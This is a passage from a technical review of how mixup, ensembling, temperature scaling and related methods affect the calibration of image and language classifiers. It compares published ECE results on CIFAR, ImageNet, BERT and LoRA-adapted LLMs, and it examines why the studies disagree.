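Ensembles of three models were better calibrated on shifted data than their members. Scaling each member before averaging consistently gave lower ECE on shifted data than scaling the average, but scaling the average gave lower ECE on unshifted data in five of the eight tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend scaling first, whereas Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first.

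Cancelling errors can explain why both recommendations worked. Averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, and a shift in the data can then offset that underconfidence. The improvement across eight realistic tasks was not just luck, because shifts that lower accuracy usually move models towards overconfidence. But the size of this effect varies, and the ensemble is often less well calibrated if no shift occurs. Scaling before averaging therefore makes sense for a hospital that expects to change scanners, and scaling afterwards makes sense for one whose images will stay the same.

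This account also fits their finding that adding unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out data used for recalibration made single models better calibrated under shift but often made ensembles worse. The textures presumably raised the temperature and lowered confidence, which helped single models because they were overconfident, but not ensembles of scaled members, whose confidence was already lower.

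*Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) compared its own method with several others, including mixup, on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Most of the methods still had high ECE under severe corruption, although the paper's method kept it relatively low.

### Unknown classes and random noise

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether mixup lowers a network's confidence on inputs unlike its training data. They trained a VGG-16 on the ten classes of STL-10, then tested it on ImageNet images from other classes and on random noise. The score below is the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50.

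| Method | Unknown classes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.6 | 73.3 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 | 83.3 | 95.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| MC-dropout | 78.9 | 70.6 |

Mixup helped a great deal with noise but only slightly with unknown classes, which are the more realistic danger. Both results come from one network trained on one dataset.

The poor result for temperature scaling is hard to explain. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute it to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the score depends only on how the images rank by confidence, so a uniform reduction would not change it. With ten classes, temperature scaling can change the ranking somewhat, but a fall from 81 to 56 is surprisingly large. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave the most uncertain predictions of all their methods when networks trained on CIFAR-10 received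 images of house numbers, so the weakness may be specific to Thulasidasan and colleagues' experiment.

Blends of training images always lie between real examples, so Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested inputs outside that region by adding increasingly large random changes to the images. As the changes grew, the network trained without mixup first lost confidence and then regained it, which would defeat any system that relies on a confidence threshold. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually along with its accuracy. Under a very large change, the mixup network was still right about 25 per cent of the time, while the other network did no better than guessing.

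For ensembles, Rahaman and Thiery compared predictive entropy on CIFAR-10 images with predictive entropy on CIFAR-100 classes that look different from anything in CIFAR-10. The medians differed by 0.342 for single models, 0.359 for their average and 0.521 for the average after temperature scaling. Averaging alone hardly helped, and the increase after scaling is weaker evidence than it looks, because a temperature below 1 can spread the entropies further apart without changing which images have higher entropy. The ranking score in the table above would have been a better test.

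Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers on bacterial DNA, with ten known classes and 60 unknown ones. Deep ensembles again did best, but on a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, fewer than 65 per cent of the ensembles' predictions with at least 90 per cent confidence were correct.

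## Modified mixup methods as tests of the explanations

Several groups have modified mixup to repair its effect on calibration. Each modification is based on a guess about what goes wrong, so it can also test that guess. If the guess is right, removing the supposed cause should restore the calibration of plain training and keep most of mixup's gain in accuracy. However, most of the methods change more than one thing, so the tests rarely isolate a single cause.

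### Mixup only for overconfident classes

Wen and colleagues, who had found mixup ensembles to be underconfident, reasoned that mixup lowers confidence on every class although only some classes need it. A CIFAR-10 network finds cars and ships easy, and cats and dogs hard. Their method, CAMixup, therefore switches mixup on and off by class. After each epoch it computes the accuracy and mean confidence for every class $i$ on 2,500 images held out from training, and applies this rule in the next epoch:

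$$\text{mixup for class } i = \begin{cases} \text{off} & \text{if } \text{acc}(C_i) > \text{conf}(C_i) \\ \text{on} & \text{if } \text{acc}(C_i) \le \text{conf}(C_i) \end{cases}$$

Over 250 epochs of BatchEnsemble training, the rule turned mixup on for cars and ships in fewer than 10 per cent of epochs, and for cats and dogs in more than 80 per cent. Each cell below gives the result for plain training, then mixup, then CAMixup, in per cent:

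| Ensemble and dataset | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.22 → 96.98 → 96.94 | 1.8 → 6.4 → 1.2 | 12.9 → 9.3 → 9.7 |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 81.85 → 83.12 → 83.02 | 2.8 → 9.7 → 2.3 | 19.1 → 8.8 → 8.9 |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.66 → 97.11 → 96.95 | 0.78 → 6.15 → 1.92 | 9.8 → 8.0 → 4.4 |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 82.7 → 83.90 → 83.68 | 2.1 → 9.42 → 5.22 | 13.8 → 8.9 → 8.6 |

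With BatchEnsemble, CAMixup kept more than 90 per cent of mixup's accuracy gain and had a lower ECE than training without mixup. On ImageNet, a BatchEnsemble trained with CAMixup reached 77.4 per cent accuracy with an ECE of 1.5 per cent, compared with 77.0 and 2.0 per cent without mixup. With deep ensembles, CAMixup removed only part of the increase in calibration error caused by mixup, and ECE on CIFAR-100 was still two and a half times the level without mixup.

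Wen and colleagues suggest that mixup deep ensembles are harder to repair because they are worse calibrated to begin with. That is true of the ensembles that also used AugMix, but not of those in the table, where mixup left both kinds of ensemble with nearly the same ECE.

A more likely reason is that the rule adjusts the confidence of each member, not of their average. Wen and colleagues counted the mixup epochs separately for each member, which suggests that the rule uses each member's own confidence gap. If every member has a gap near zero, the average must be underconfident by at least the accuracy it gains over the members' mean, as Wu and Gales proved. BatchEnsemble members share most of their weights, so averaging probably changes their predictions less. Computing the gap from the averaged predictions during training would test this explanation.

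With CAMixup, ECE on corrupted images hardly rose for BatchEnsemble, and it almost halved for deep ensembles on CIFAR-10-C. If mixup helped on these images only because its underconfidence offset the overconfidence that corruption causes, restoring confidence should have undone the benefit. The mixup deep ensemble was probably still underconfident on many mildly corrupted images, so raising its confidence helped. CAMixup also keeps mixing the hard classes, which corruption may harm most.

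Wen and colleagues also tried selecting individual images for mixup. They counted how often the network went from classifying each image correctly to getting it wrong, and applied mixup only to images with counts above the median. This beat the class rule on most measures on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100.

### Recovering one-class targets from blended images

Wang and colleagues blame the soft labels, because their variants of mixup with one-class labels were easier to recalibrate. Those variants lost most of mixup's accuracy gain. Their next method, mixup inference in training, tries to keep the gain by blending the same two images twice with different weights:

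$$\tilde{x}_1 = \lambda_1 x_a + (1-\lambda_1)x_b, \qquad \tilde{x}_2 = \lambda_2 x_a + (1-\lambda_2)x_b$$

If the network's logits $f$ change linearly between the two images, these are two equations with two unknowns, and one can solve them for the logits of the original images:

$$z_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)f(\tilde{x}_1) - (1-\lambda_1)f(\tilde{x}_2)}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}, \qquad z_b = \frac{\lambda_1 f(\tilde{x}_2) - \lambda_2 f(\tilde{x}_1)}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

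(The paper's formula for $z_b$ swaps the two outputs, evidently a misprint.) The training loss then compares $z_a$ with the one-class label of the first image and $z_b$ with that of the second. The network trains only on blended images, but no target divides probability between classes.

For example, a cat picture and a dog picture can be blended twice with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, once with more cat and once with more dog. If the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by 3 for the mostly cat blend and falls short by 3 for the mostly dog blend, the recovered differences are +5 for the cat picture and −5 for the dog picture. With only these two classes, confidence rises from 95.3 to 99.3 per cent.

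Dividing by $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ also magnifies errors. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the formula for $z_a$ multiplies the two outputs, and any errors in them, by 5.5 and 4.5. Wang and colleagues therefore require the weights to differ by more than one half.

They tested a version that recovers the outputs only at the last layer, and one that also separates and remixes the internal representations after every block of the network. The table shows the average change from plain training in percentage points, with $\alpha = 1$ throughout:

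| Dataset | Recalibrated ECE: mixup | Last layer | All blocks | Accuracy: mixup | Last layer | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | +0.36 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.40 | −1.55 | +0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.04 | +1.53 | +1.12 | +1.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.10 | −0.24 | −0.53 | +3.55 | +2.24 | +3.38 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +0.51 | +0.21 | −0.08 | −0.87 | −0.41 | +1.83 |

The last-layer version performs less well than the version with all blocks, but it is a cleaner experiment because it blends only the input images, as mixup does, and changes mainly the targets. It had a lower recalibrated ECE than plain training on three of the four datasets, and kept about 70 per cent of mixup's accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 and 60 per cent on CIFAR-100. Much of that gain therefore doesn't need soft targets. The further improvement from using all blocks may come from mixing internal representations,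 which ordinary mixup doesn't do.

All the calibration differences are fractions of a point. On Tiny-ImageNet, the small average improvement of the all-blocks version comes almost entirely from one pretrained ResNet-152; three of the other five networks got slightly worse.

Wang and colleagues had first tried the recovery at test time, on networks already trained with ordinary mixup. They blended each test image with random partners, recovered its logits and averaged 15 results. ECE after recalibration fell for 13 of 16 networks, but an ordinary ensemble using the same amount of computation did at least as well.

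An independent comparison in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* seems to contradict them. It reports the ECE of both methods, apparently without temperature scaling, and ordinary mixup had the lower ECE in seven of nine cases. On CIFAR-100, the average ECE over four networks was 15.0 per cent for plain training, 4.9 for mixup and 8.1 for mixup inference in training. The results probably conflict only because some were measured before rescaling and others after. One-class targets leave a network overconfident until its outputs are rescaled, so mixup inference in training should look worse than mixup on raw ECE and better on recalibrated ECE. It also raises the training time of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 3.8 to 7.0 hours.

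### Adding unblended images

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, offer another diagnosis. A mixup network practically never trains on an unblended image, so it learns to give a softened answer to everything. Their remedy keeps the ordinary loss and adds mixup as a second term:

$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(p(x_i), y_i\bigr) + \eta\,\text{CE}\bigl(p(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i\bigr)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the log loss on one example. For a soft label, it is the average of the log losses for each class, weighted by that class's share of the label. Results varied little with $\eta$, and a value of 1 worked well.

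For ordinary mixup, cross-validation usually selects a mixing strength $\alpha$ of about 0.2. With the extra term, it selected 10 or 20, at which most blends are close to half and half. The network now learns from clean images as well, so the blends no longer need to resemble them.

To see what the networks had learned, Pinto and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and moved from one image to the other in 20 steps. The plain network's predictions were nearly certain at every step, while the mixup network's were uncertain at almost every step, including on the original images. The RegMixup network's predictions were certain near the originals and uncertain in between.

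They then tested whether uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. The last three columns give the probability, in per cent, that the network is less certain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.1 | 76.6 | 88.6 | 96.0 | 86.4 |
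| Mixup | 97.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| RegMixup | 97.5 | 83.1 | 89.6 | 96.7 | 90.2 |

Mixup made the separation worse on all three sets, but Thulasidasan and colleagues had found that it helped slightly with unknown classes. Their result came from one VGG-16 on STL-10 and this one from a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, so the effect may depend on the network or the data. RegMixup was best in every column, though the ranking scores don't measure calibration.

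The diagnosis also fits heavy mixing better than light mixing. At $\alpha = 0.2$, about 42 per cent of blends contain less than 1 per cent of the weaker image, compared with only 2 per cent at $\alpha = 1$, so with light mixing the network in effect still trains on plenty of clean examples.

MaC-Cal, the method in the stochastic-masking paper, also returns to clean images, but only after the main training. It first trains a network by any method, such as mixup. It then replaces the final classifier with a small new one, freezes the rest of the network, and trains the new classifier for 40 epochs on the original images with one-class labels. In each epoch it switches off a random subset of the new classifier's connections, and it adjusts how many according to the difference between confidence and a scaled-down training accuracy.

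Adding this second stage after mixup lowered average ECE from 2.4 to 1.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 4.9 to 3.3 per cent on CIFAR-100, while accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. Mixup's accuracy gain therefore seems to come from the features the network extracts, and the confidence can be corrected in the last step. The paper also reports a fall from 7.5 to 0.6 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, but elsewhere it lists mixup's ECE on that dataset as 3.3 per cent, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

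This is weak evidence about mixup itself, because the second stage helped almost every network, including overconfident ones trained without mixup. For one such network on CIFAR-100, retraining with masks lowered ECE only from 16.0 to 13.1 per cent, while retraining with masks and also blocking updates to the switched-off connections lowered it to 2.9 per cent. Retraining a mixup network's classifier on clean images without masks would give a more informative comparison.

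### Penalties that act on confidence or on the loss

Maroñas and colleagues argue that mixup goes wrong because its blending rule takes no account of how uncertain the data are. They add a penalty that compares confidence with accuracy within each training batch:

$$L = \text{CE} + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2$$

This is close to a squared ECE, and with a single bin ($M = 1$) it is the squared confidence gap of the batch. The cross-entropy term has to stay, since a network could otherwise satisfy the penalty by always stating the base rates of the classes. A second version of the penalty compares each individual confidence with the accuracy of its bin, but the version above usually worked better. Average ECE in per cent was:

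| Dataset | Plain | Penalty only | Mixup | Mixup and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41 | 3.37 | 4.35 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.57 | 11.31 | 3.71 | 2.42 |
| SVHN | 1.90 | 1.87 | 5.00 | 2.17 |
| Birds | 2.39 | 2.70 | 14.22 | 4.95 |
| Cars | 2.06 | 2.76 | 18.13 | 2.84 |

The penalty reversed most of the harm mixup did to calibration. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of mixup's, except on Cars, where it rose by 3 points. With MMCE, an earlier calibration penalty, mixup still had an ECE of 12 to 13 per cent on Birds and Cars.

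Without mixup, the penalty did almost nothing, even for the badly overconfident networks on CIFAR-100. Maroñas and colleagues explain that a network that classifies nearly every training image correctly with nearly full confidence has no gap between confidence and accuracy on the training data, so the penalty has nothing to correct. They tried computing the penalty on held-out images instead, but the network then learned to classify those images correctly and stayed just as confident.

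This asymmetry shows that the penalty raises a mixup network's confidence, because the network is also right about most of its training images but not confident enough. The penalty's success confirms that mixup's error was underconfidence. It is only weak evidence for the broader diagnosis, because a training accuracy near 100 per cent gives almost no information about which images are ambiguous. If the diagnosis is right, the penalty should also work best on the original images. The paper contradicts itself on this point, stating in one place that blended images generally gave better results and in another that they did so only for Birds and some CIFAR-100 networks.

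Hu and colleagues penalize the loss's sensitivity to its input. Their starting point is Wasserstein robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst data distribution within a set distance of the real one, where distance measures how far one would have to move the examples. Solving that problem directly is hard, so they use an approximation that adds the size of the loss gradient to the ordinary loss $\ell$:

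$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i + \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_x \ell_i \rVert^q\right)^{1/q}$$

The penalty roughly halved mixup's ECE in their main experiment. Their tests at other mixing strengths put that in perspective. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 result without and then with the penalty, in per cent; NoisyMix is the variant that also adds noise and mixes internal representations:

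| Method | $\alpha$ | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.2 | 95.7 → 95.8 | 2.5 → 1.1 | 77.0 → 78.0 | 10.1 → 11.0 |
| Mixup | 1 | 95.7 → 96.0 | 14.7 → 6.0 | 79.2 → 79.7 | 12.6 → 7.5 |
| NoisyMix | 0.2 | 95.6 → 95.4 | 4.5 → 1.7 | 91.5 → 91.3 | 4.2 → 2.7 |
| NoisyMix | 1 | 95.3 → 95.6 | 20.4 → 11.1 | 91.5 → 91.6 | 21.2 → 10.7 |

Lowering $\alpha$ reduced ECE on clean images more than the penalty did. NoisyMix with $\alpha = 0.2$ and no penalty had less than half the ECE of NoisyMix with $\alpha = 1$ and the penalty, on both clean and corrupted images, and was equally accurate. On CIFAR-100, however, the lower $\alpha$ reduced NoisyMix's clean accuracy by about 3 points.

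For ordinary mixup at $\alpha = 0.2$, the penalty raised ECE on corrupted images from 10.1 to 11.0 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and from 8.5 to 10.7 per cent on CIFAR-100-C. This would be expected if the penalty removes underconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of corruption. For NoisyMix at the same $\alpha$, the penalty raised ECE from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent on CIFAR-100-C but lowered it on CIFAR-10-C. NoisyMix loses little accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, so its networks probably stay underconfident there.

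It is unclear why the penalty raises confidence. Hu and colleagues point to the stability of the loss around each example, but a stable loss doesn't obviously mean a confident network. If the penalty worked as intended, its weight $\rho$ should also matter, yet mixup's ECE on CIFAR-10 stayed between 5.8 and 7.5 per cent, with no trend, as $\rho$ increased fiftyfold. All these figures come from single training runs.

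### Networks that train on their own predictions

Mixup has been applied to semi-supervised learning, where networks are usually overconfident without it. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In the common method FixMatch, the network predicts the class of an unlabelled image and, if it is confident enough, trains on that prediction as a "pseudo-label". In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 65 per cent of the predictions FixMatch made with over 90 per cent confidence on CIFAR-100 were right.

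They argue that random mixup can make matters worse here by blending two wrong pseudo-labels. CalibrateMix always pairs a labelled image with a pseudo-labelled one, and an easy image with a hard one. It measures difficulty by the margin, the logit of the assigned class minus the highest other logit, averaged over training. It also prefers partners that look unlike each other, and like RegMixup it adds the blends to the existing losses. ECE with FixMatch was, in per cent:

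| Dataset | Labels per class | No mixup | Random mixup | CalibrateMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| SVHN | 4 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| STL-10 | 4 | 32.7 | 35.6 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 35.9 | 38.1 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 21.2 | 14.8 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

With four labels per class, when pseudo-labels are least reliable, random mixup raised ECE on three of four datasets, and careful pairing avoided this. With 100 labels per class on CIFAR-100, the pairing made no difference to calibration, and random mixup was 1.5 points more accurate. These results support the diagnosis, although random mixup's results varied by several points between runs on some datasets. A test with SoftMatch, a related method that weights pseudo-labels, supports it too. When Rahman and colleagues also allowed blends of two labelled or two pseudo-labelled images,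 ECE on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class rose from 23.1 to 30.6 per cent.

Their results with SoftMatch suggest that the effect of label smoothing depends on the starting ECE. Smoothing raised ECE in all six settings where ECE began at 4.3 per cent or less, and lowered it in all four where it began at 13.2 per cent or more. With FixMatch and FlexMatch, another method of this family, smoothing seldom raised ECE, and never by more than 0.3 percentage points.

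### How the diagnoses compare

Soft labels can't be the whole cause of mixup's underconfidence. At $\alpha = 10$, the larger label weight in a RegMixup blend averages 0.59, compared with 0.75 for ordinary mixup at $\alpha = 1$, yet the network still classifies clean images with high confidence. Underconfidence seems to require both soft labels and too few clean examples to contrast with them. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that softening the labels of unblended images did more harm than full mixup.

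RegMixup also counts against manifold intrusion, the idea that blended images can coincide with real images of another class. Near-even blends should do this most often, but RegMixup mostly uses such blends and still improves accuracy.

The case for matching mixup to the existing confidence gap is stronger, because CAMixup does this directly and succeeds with BatchEnsemble. CAMixup has trouble with deep ensembles, which suggests a limit that the other methods would share. Even if a method produces well-calibrated members, their average will still be underconfident and need separate temperature scaling.

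The interventions don't explain why mixup worsened calibration so much more on Birds and Cars than on SVHN, when plain networks were about equally well calibrated on all three datasets. The penalty of Maroñas and colleagues reduced the calibration error on all three, but it would do so regardless of what had lowered the confidence.

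## Studies of pretrained and language models

Most of the networks in the experiments described so far were trained on small image datasets and were overconfident to begin with. Many systems now use large pretrained models, which may not start out overconfident.

### Underconfidence in newer image models

In his 2023 survey, Wang describes deep networks as mainly overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the opposite in three newer networks. They report that Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that vision transformers were better calibrated than older networks and handled shifted data better.

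Hekler and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 and two older transformers, ViT and Swin, with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design features taken from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. On ImageNet, the reliability diagrams of the three newer networks showed underconfidence. ConvNeXt had 86.2 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 9.4 per cent, while ViT had 81.8 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 3.8 per cent. The paper doesn't list signed gaps, but if ConvNeXt is underconfident at nearly every confidence level, its gap is about +9 points and its mean confidence is about 77 per cent.

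Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 per cent and ViT's to 2.1 per cent. ConvNeXt's error was therefore mostly in its overall level of confidence, as in networks trained with heavy mixup, and may have the same cause. Hekler and colleagues mention strong augmentation and regularization as possible reasons for the underconfidence, and the newer methods they cite include CutMix, which mixes labels. They did not test whether these caused it. Pretraining on a large image collection can't be the whole explanation, because the older ViT was pretrained this way too.

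The newer networks' underconfidence helped their calibration on shifted images, because it offset the overconfidence that shift tends to cause. Their ECE fell as the corruptions in ImageNet-C grew stronger. On ImageNetV2, their ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on ImageNet, while the older networks' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. Mixup ensembles benefited in the same way on corrupted images. Recalibrating on clean images can undo this benefit. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest.

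Fine-tuning seems to remove the underconfidence found in some pretrained networks. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin-lesion photographs and retinal scans. When they corrupted the skin-lesion images, ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. A clearly underconfident network would at first have become better calibrated, so these networks had probably lost their underconfidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore needs to be measured after fine-tuning, on the task itself.

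CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, can classify pictures without training on the task. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) reports that CLIP's ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 improved at a temperature near 0.5. That temperature raises confidence, so CLIP was probably underconfident without it.

### Language models before and after fine-tuning

A language model can act as a classifier on multiple-choice questions through the probabilities it gives to the answer letters. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe pretrained language models as reasonably well calibrated but prone to becoming overconfident when fine-tuned for a particular task. Xie and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. Between an early and a late training step, accuracy rose from 93.0 to 93.4 per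 cent and ECE from 2.8 to 6.3 per cent.

Size alone doesn't seem to cause poor calibration. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that larger language models were usually better calibrated than smaller ones, whereas Guo and colleagues had found the reverse for image networks.

With chat models, researchers often ask for a confidence figure as part of the answer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares such figures with accuracy at telling real portraits from generated ones. Here are some of the gaps, converted so that negative values mean overconfidence:

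| Model | Tested | Confidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | June 2026 | −29 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | June 2026 | −28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | −0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | +5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | +5.7 |

The best models of July 2026 were thus close to calibrated on this task, and two were mildly underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the direction of miscalibration also depends on the questions, with models leaning towards underconfidence as a task got easier. Lowering confidence uniformly would therefore improve calibration for some of these models and worsen it for others.

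### Mixup on word embeddings and hidden states

Mixup for text blends representations inside the network instead of the sentences themselves. Zhang and Vaidya (2021), in *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration*, tried three places to do this in BERT, an early pretrained language model. They blended the word embeddings position by position, the hidden states of a randomly chosen layer, or the single vector that represents the whole sentence at the end. They used a mixing strength of 1 on most tasks. Raw ECE in per cent was:

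| Task | Training examples | Plain | Embeddings | Random layer | Sentence vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25,000 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Film reviews | 32 | 29.0 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 21.0 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| News topics | 32 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Grammatical or not | 8,551 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Inference between sentences | 2,491 | 27.6 | – | – | 20.8 |
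| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | 24.8 | – | – | 21.8 |

In Zhang and Vaidya's experiments with BERT, mixup lowered ECE on every task, as it had for the small text networks of Thulasidasan and colleagues. Blending word by word, which can merge a noun with a verb, reduced performance somewhat on the grammar task, but blending sentence vectors did not. On the last two tasks, Zhang and Vaidya tried only sentence vectors, and most of the calibration error remained. Without mixup, BERT answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly and had an ECE of 24.8 per cent. If all of that error is overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 98 per cent.

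Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, got much worse results from ordinary mixup with $\alpha = 0.4$. They fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa on three tasks and tested each model on its own task and on a related but shifted dataset. Each cell gives BERT's raw and then its recalibrated ECE in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Test data | Plain | Mixup, embeddings | Mixup, last layer | Guided mixup |
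|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 2.5 → 1.1 | 7.7 → 3.2 | 3.2 → 1.8 | 1.3 → 0.8 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 2.7 → 1.0 | 9.0 → 3.4 | 8.6 → 6.1 | 2.1 → 1.0 |
| SWAG (common sense) | 2.5 → 0.9 | 7.1 → 2.1 | 5.2 → 1.1 | 2.0 → 0.8 |
| MNLI (shifted from SNLI) | 7.1 → 3.6 | 19.5 → 3.6 | 12.9 → 2.3 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted from QQP) | 8.5 → 7.2 | 11.7 → 5.0 | 12.1 → 8.0 | 5.7 → 3.2 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted from SWAG) | 12.6 → 12.8 | 10.9 → 4.2 | 9.8 → 5.1 | 5.5 → 4.1 |

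Blending embeddings worsened the calibration of both BERT and RoBERTa on the original tasks, before and after temperature scaling. It also lowered BERT's accuracy on SWAG from 79.4 to 75.0 per cent. On shifted data, after temperature scaling, it gave lower ECE than plain training in five of six cases, although one of the five was practically a tie.

The two BERT studies may disagree because their plain models were not equally well calibrated to begin with. Park and Caragea trained for at most three epochs, and their plain models had an ECE of 2 to 3 per cent on the original tasks. Zhang and Vaidya trained for five or ten epochs, and their plain models had an ECE of 5 per cent or more. Mixing strength can't explain the disagreement, since the study with the heavier mixing got the better results.

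But this explanation is correct only if mixup made Park and Caragea's models underconfident, and they don't report the direction of the error. The HellaSWAG result gives some reason for doubt. The mixup model was right on only 33 per cent of those questions, so it was almost certainly overconfident there, and temperature scaling must have reduced its ECE by lowering its confidence. If the temperature was fitted on SWAG, the model was overconfident on SWAG as well. The plain results also come from an earlier paper by Desai and Durrett, so differences in how the two groups trained their models may explain part of the gap.

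Park and Caragea's guided mixup pairs easy examples with hard ones, using the same measure of difficulty as the later CalibrateMix. It blends each example separately with its most similar and least similar partners, measuring similarity by how strongly each logit affects the loss. After scaling, guided mixup was hardly better than plain training on the original tasks but clearly better on two of the three shifted ones.

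Guided mixup also keeps the ordinary loss on unblended examples, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.1 for each blend. RegMixup had shown with images that unblended examples can prevent underconfidence. When Park and Caragea replaced the chosen partners with random ones from the opposite difficulty group, BERT's raw ECE rose from 1.7 to 6.0 per cent on QQP but only from 1.9 to 2.3 per cent on SNLI, so the choice of partners matters on some tasks. They did not test fully random pairs together with the ordinary loss, a comparison that would show how much the unblended examples contribute.

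Xie and colleagues tested mixup on larger and newer language models, with a mixing strength of 0.2. They trained only small added matrices, or LoRA adapters. Raw ECE without and then with mixup was, in per cent:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2 → 10.5 | 6.5 → 6.2 | 6.4 → 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 → 12.8 | 6.8 → 6.1 | 5.8 → 4.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.1 → 4.4 | 2.4 → 1.3 | 3.6 → 2.9 |

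ECE fell in all nine cases, most on ARC-Challenge, which has the fewest training questions and had the largest calibration error to begin with. Accuracy fell by up to 1.7 points for the Llama models on the two ARC sets and otherwise rose slightly. Light mixing had a similar effect on the paper's image networks. The paper reports no results after temperature scaling, so it is unknown whether mixup would keep its advantage.

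Mixup improved calibration less on datasets the model had not been fine-tuned on. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy and tested it on three other datasets, mixup lowered ECE by only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. ECE on CommonsenseQA was still 23.8 per cent with mixup.

Label smoothing had a lower ECE than mixup in six of the nine cases with equal-width bins, but in only three with equally filled bins. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, label smoothing's ECE was 1.8 per cent with equal-width bins and 4.6 per cent with equally filled bins. These models give most answers very high confidence, so most predictions can fall into a single equal-width bin.

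Mixup inference in training, which recovers one-class targets from blended inputs, had a lower raw ECE than mixup in seven of the nine cases. This is surprising if soft labels keep confidence down. But Xie and colleagues ran mixup inference in training with a mixing strength of 0.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the targets.

### Ensembles of adapters

An ensemble of complete language models is expensive. A copy of LLaMA-13b takes 25 gigabytes, but a LoRA adapter for it takes only 30 megabytes, so several members can share one copy of the model. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five adapters for each of six sets of multiple-choice questions and averaged the predicted probabilities. The ECE figures are raw, and the last column gives the log loss of a model that considers every answer equally likely:

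| Question set | Training examples | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss | Log loss of an even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83 | 6 | 0.58 | 1.61 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85 | 7 | 0.58 | 1.39 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86 | 9 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69 | 19 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
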